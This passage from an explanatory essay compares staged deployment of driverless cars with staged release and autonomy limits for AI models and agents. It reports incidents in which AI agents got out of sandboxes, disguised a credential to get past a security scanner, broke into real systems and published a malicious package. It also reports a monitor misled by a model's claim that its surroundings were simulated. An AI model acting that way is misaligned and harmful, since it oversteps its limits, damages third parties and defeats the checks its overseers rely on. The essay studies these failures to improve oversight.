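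But regulators can usually allow a short trial instead of choosing between a full launch and a year's delay. About 750,000 miles without a serious crash would be enough to rule out the bad system at 95% confidence, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph could drive that far in less than two weeks. If the system is good, that delay will lead to about three more crashes. If it is bad, it will probably cause about three crashes in the trial instead of 400 over the year. Showing that a system is slightly safer than people takes far longer, so a regulator who demands that proof before any expansion may allow more deaths than one who first screens out systems that are much worse.

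A short trial works only if the fault appears during it. Cruise's cars could have driven 750,000 miles without meeting a pedestrian knocked into their path by another car. Companies can look for such faults in simulation, but they have to think of the situation or build a simulator that produces it by chance.

Moving too fast can also cause a long delay. Cruise's whole driverless fleet came off the road because of one crash and the company's failure to disclose part of what happened. Koopman wrote in 2024 that the industry was still dealing with the aftermath. If Cruise's cars would eventually have been safer than human drivers, the shutdown also meant losing some of the lives they might have saved.

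The argument for expanding quickly is therefore strongest when a company with a long record wants to run more of the same cars on similar streets. It is weaker for the first freeway trips or for a new company's software, because the evidence that the cars are safer does not yet cover those cases.

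## How are AI models and agents given more freedom?

AI developers loosen limits in stages, both on who may use a model and on what an agent built on it may do without asking. These limits can change separately. A company might let ten employees use an agent that edits the company's source code without asking, or give a hundred million people a chatbot that can only write replies. Wider access mainly exposes more people to the model's mistakes, though it also brings in people who want to misuse it. An agent with more freedom is harder to correct in time, and its mistakes do more harm if it also gets new tools.

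### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt at staged access with its language model GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. In February, OpenAI published only a version with 124 million, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers who studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. By November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

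This was weak support for the last step. A smaller model that writes less convincingly is a poor test of a larger one, and people who used GPT-2 for propaganda had no reason to report it. OpenAI also couldn't take back a version it had released, because anyone could keep a copy of the weights, the file of parameters. It could delay the next version, but it couldn't stop others from building the same model. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

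### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI runs its most capable models on its own servers, so it can restrict or withdraw them later. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current stages. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to a new stage. The table is based on a detailed account by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

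| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated system without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Repeated attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break the isolation |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
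| Release | Whatever outside users connect it to | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse | More safety tests, automated attacks, and alerts from staff use; outside testers for the most capable models |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mostly on isolation while a model is in training. When staff start using the model, the potential harm increases more than the small number of users might suggest, because a mistake can now affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

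Some tests for this stage replay real work. Before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about ordinary office work, but it only compares Astra with an older model, so Astra's rate of misbehaviour could still be too high.

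The reviews depend on tests and on how the model behaved at the previous stage, not on the model's own estimate of its reliability. This makes sense because agents predict their own failures poorly. 日本時事新聞 lists the kinds of test but no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how much misbehaviour would block a move.

The first stage is no longer clearly safe either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge during development itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI accepts that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration, although California already requires them for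 testing driverless cars.

### Why a better test score can tighten the limits

An AI model that scores better on some tests gets stricter limits, whereas a robot that avoids more obstacles is allowed to move faster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold for a dangerous ability. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. These tests help show how severe a failure could be, since a model that is better at breaking into computers could do more damage if it misbehaved or someone misused it. Developers need other tests to find out how likely misbehavior or misuse is.

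When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that an internal advisory group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. So the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the evidence is good enough, whereas a carmaker in California has to convince the DMV.

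Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then offered advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned a larger programme for defenders.

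The general release also began with a limited group of organisations, but OpenAI planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days of use by that group would reveal only common problems, so nearly all the evidence for the wider release had to come from tests and staff use.

Some of that evidence is hard to interpret. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

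Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not really independent, and OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also limits who can use the strongest abilities and investigates suspicious accounts.

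As with driverless cars, these limits have drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Problems that tests miss

Developers who favour limited early release argue that nobody can anticipate every failure. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this case in general terms, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. While a few staff were using a new model that could work alone for very long periods, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught.

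In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

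OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run, because each step in a harmful sequence can seem acceptable on its own. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

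The early trial worked as intended because the model had few users and OpenAI could stop it. The evidence for restoring access is less convincing. Replaying known failures can't show whether the monitor would catch new ones, and the staff's few quiet weeks of use are a short record that covers only one setting. In a different setting, an internal cybersecurity test in early July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

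### Releases that nobody can undo

The main objection to learning from early release is that some releases are permanent. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, people can copy them, remove the model's safety training and run it indefinitely. In Christiano's terms, there is no limit on k, the number of decisions the model makes before its developers can correct it, so small harms can add up without limit.

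A developer could run a model on its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. This would reveal many faults while the developer could still fix them. But the model would run with filters and monitors that people who download the weights can leave out. Like the record of a car with a safety driver, the model's record would be weaker evidence of how it behaves without those safeguards.

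Even when a model's weights are private, some of its abilities can survive after it is withdrawn. Other developers can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and OpenAI looks for accounts that do this. Releasing a model first to a small, trusted group lowers this risk, but such a group is also less likely than the public to try strange or malicious requests. Limited release is therefore most useful for finding faults that ordinary use exposes, and the case for it is much weaker when the main danger is deliberate misuse of an ability that others can copy.

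### Five levels of autonomy

The second kind of limit is on what an agent may do without being asked. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Like the SAE's levels for cars, their levels depend on what the person still has to do.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
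|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

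Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels of autonomy with one agent researching the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, it suggests search terms while the user browses. At level 2, it drafts a plan that the user can edit, and the two divide up the reading and analysis. At level 3, it does the research itself and asks which topics to explore further, but the user can only request changes. The model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same throughout. Developers can therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, and they don't have to give a more capable agent more of it.

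"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse, write files and run programs, but asks before each step, has more agency but less autonomy. Agency matters more for how severe a failure is, while autonomy affects whether a person can catch a mistake before it does harm. A level 5 agent, whose user only observes, can be safer with harmless tools than a level 4 agent whose user approves everything without reading it.

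Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An independent body would examine an agent and certify how it behaves, so that other developers and agents would know what to expect from it. The researchers suggest measuring autonomy separately from capability, with tests in which a user works alongside the agent. Ordinary benchmarks measure only how well the agent finishes tasks alone.

A certificate would be most informative if it covered a particular combination of model, tools and environment, but developers change all three often. After each change, as after a software update to a car, someone would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied. Users can also change an agent's level. If a certified level 4 agent has a setting that approves every action automatically, its user can switch from approver to observer with one click.

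### A confidence threshold for charging stations

Some designers let an agent act without approval when its confidence is high enough. Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in charging stations. An agent makes a repair by itself when its confidence exceeds a threshold learned from data, and otherwise refers the fault to someone else. The agents work without approval because people would need a large staff to handle every incident. Cherifi gives the example of a network of 10,000 stations with 500 incidents a day.

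Cherifi tested the system on 18,000 labelled incidents in a controlled environment. It correctly diagnosed 87.6% of them and resolved 78% without a person. At that rate, the example network's agents would resolve 390 incidents a day on their own. Commercial systems that use hand-written rules reportedly resolve up to 80% of problems remotely, so the new system doesn't clearly do better, although the two figures come from different sets of incidents.

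With so many incidents, chance alone would shift the 78% by less than one percentage point. A bigger source of uncertainty is that future incidents may not resemble the recorded ones, since new vehicles and software bring new faults. In a separate test, the underlying model got 93.2% of its safety assessments right and about one in 15 wrong. That error rate is a reason to block electrically dangerous actions with fixed rules, however confident the agent is.

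Cherifi's design also retrains models every week on 80,000 to 120,000 new examples, so a threshold that suited last week's model may not suit this week's, as with Liu and colleagues' robot arm. The stations are also meant to keep working for at least 72 hours without a network connection. An uncertain agent can't ask anyone remotely while offline, so it needs a safe fallback, such as switching the charger off.

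### How people extend an agent's freedom

Most people who use agents don't set a confidence threshold. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how they give agents freedom instead, using data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and from other companies' agents that run on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%.

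Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Interruption is enough when a mistake takes time to do harm or the user can reverse it, but it comes too late if, for example, the agent has already sent an email.

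The pattern could come from good evidence, from habit, or from who keeps using the product, since people who trusted the agent from the start may be the ones who reach 750 sessions. Better performance probably played some part. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But across all users, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months, without jumps when new models came out, so people were giving the agent more freedom even when the model had not changed.

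A user's own experience with an agent can justify giving it some more freedom, but not much where failures are rare and serious. Even 750 sessions without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about 0.4% per session, and users may not notice every failure.

People also supervised simple work more closely than complex work. Among other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Still, a cautious strategy would involve closer supervision of complex tasks if agents are more likely to fail at them. Claude Code partly made up for the gap by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of difficulty, but it doesn't show that the agent asked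 at the right moments.

Requiring approval for every action may protect people less than it seems to. Users accepted 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. More direct evidence comes from a test described by the developer site Hyrax, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because people missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

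In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for many users. If the test is representative, this is a large improvement, but the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, warned that some risky actions would get through and recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

### Limiting the damage an agent can do

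Isolation and similar limits work even when the agent, the classifier and the user all make the same mistake, but each covers only some kinds of harm. An agent with read-only access can't delete a file, but it can leak one if it can also send messages. A spending limit caps the financial losses from one agent, so developers have to multiply it by the number of agents to find the total possible loss. If 200 agents can each spend $50 a day, a fault they share can cost $10,000 a day. The limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending.

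Failures also do less damage when actions can be reversed. An agent can draft an email instead of sending it, or propose a change to a program and leave a person to apply it. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of actions by other companies' agents appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions without knowing everything about the systems involved, so the true share could be different.

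Whether an action can be undone also depends on other people. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model posted to GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited them. The posting did no obvious harm, but a leaked password or medical record would have been just as hard to take back.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability. That work gives users a reason to open or abandon the sandbox. Designers also have to check every connection they leave open. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out through an internal service for downloading software packages.

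Since isolation can fail, the time it takes to stop an agent matters too. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was training on a search task found another gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. OpenAI's new control system halts a model within 35 seconds of an order, by which time such an agent would have taken three or four more actions. However, OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem. At the same rate, a group of that size would take about 35,000 actions in those 35 seconds, in addition to any it took before the order.

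### A test environment connected to real systems

Developers often let models attempt dangerous things in a simulation, on the assumption that failures there do no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this assumption was false. Several Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access. However, a configuration mistake in the exercises, which an outside company had built, left them online, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

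Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, which is standard in such exercises and reasonable if the environment is isolated. Attacks were therefore likely, but everyone believed they would do little harm. Because of the mistake, the environment wasn't isolated, and nothing else limited the harm. Telling the models that they had no internet access didn't limit it either, and gave them a reason to treat real systems as fake.

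Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly. The models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued the task even when it could do harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

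Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of such serious behaviour. The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed by July, but when researchers recreated the essential features of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The earlier tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, so thousands more runs of them would probably not have helped.

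Two newer models took harmful actions less often in the recreated exercise, about 30% of the time. They did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. It also says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate UK government test, where staff had deliberately given it internet access.

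Anthropic has since tightened its requirements for outside companies that run unreleased models without safeguards, and added monitors. In retrospective tests, monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.
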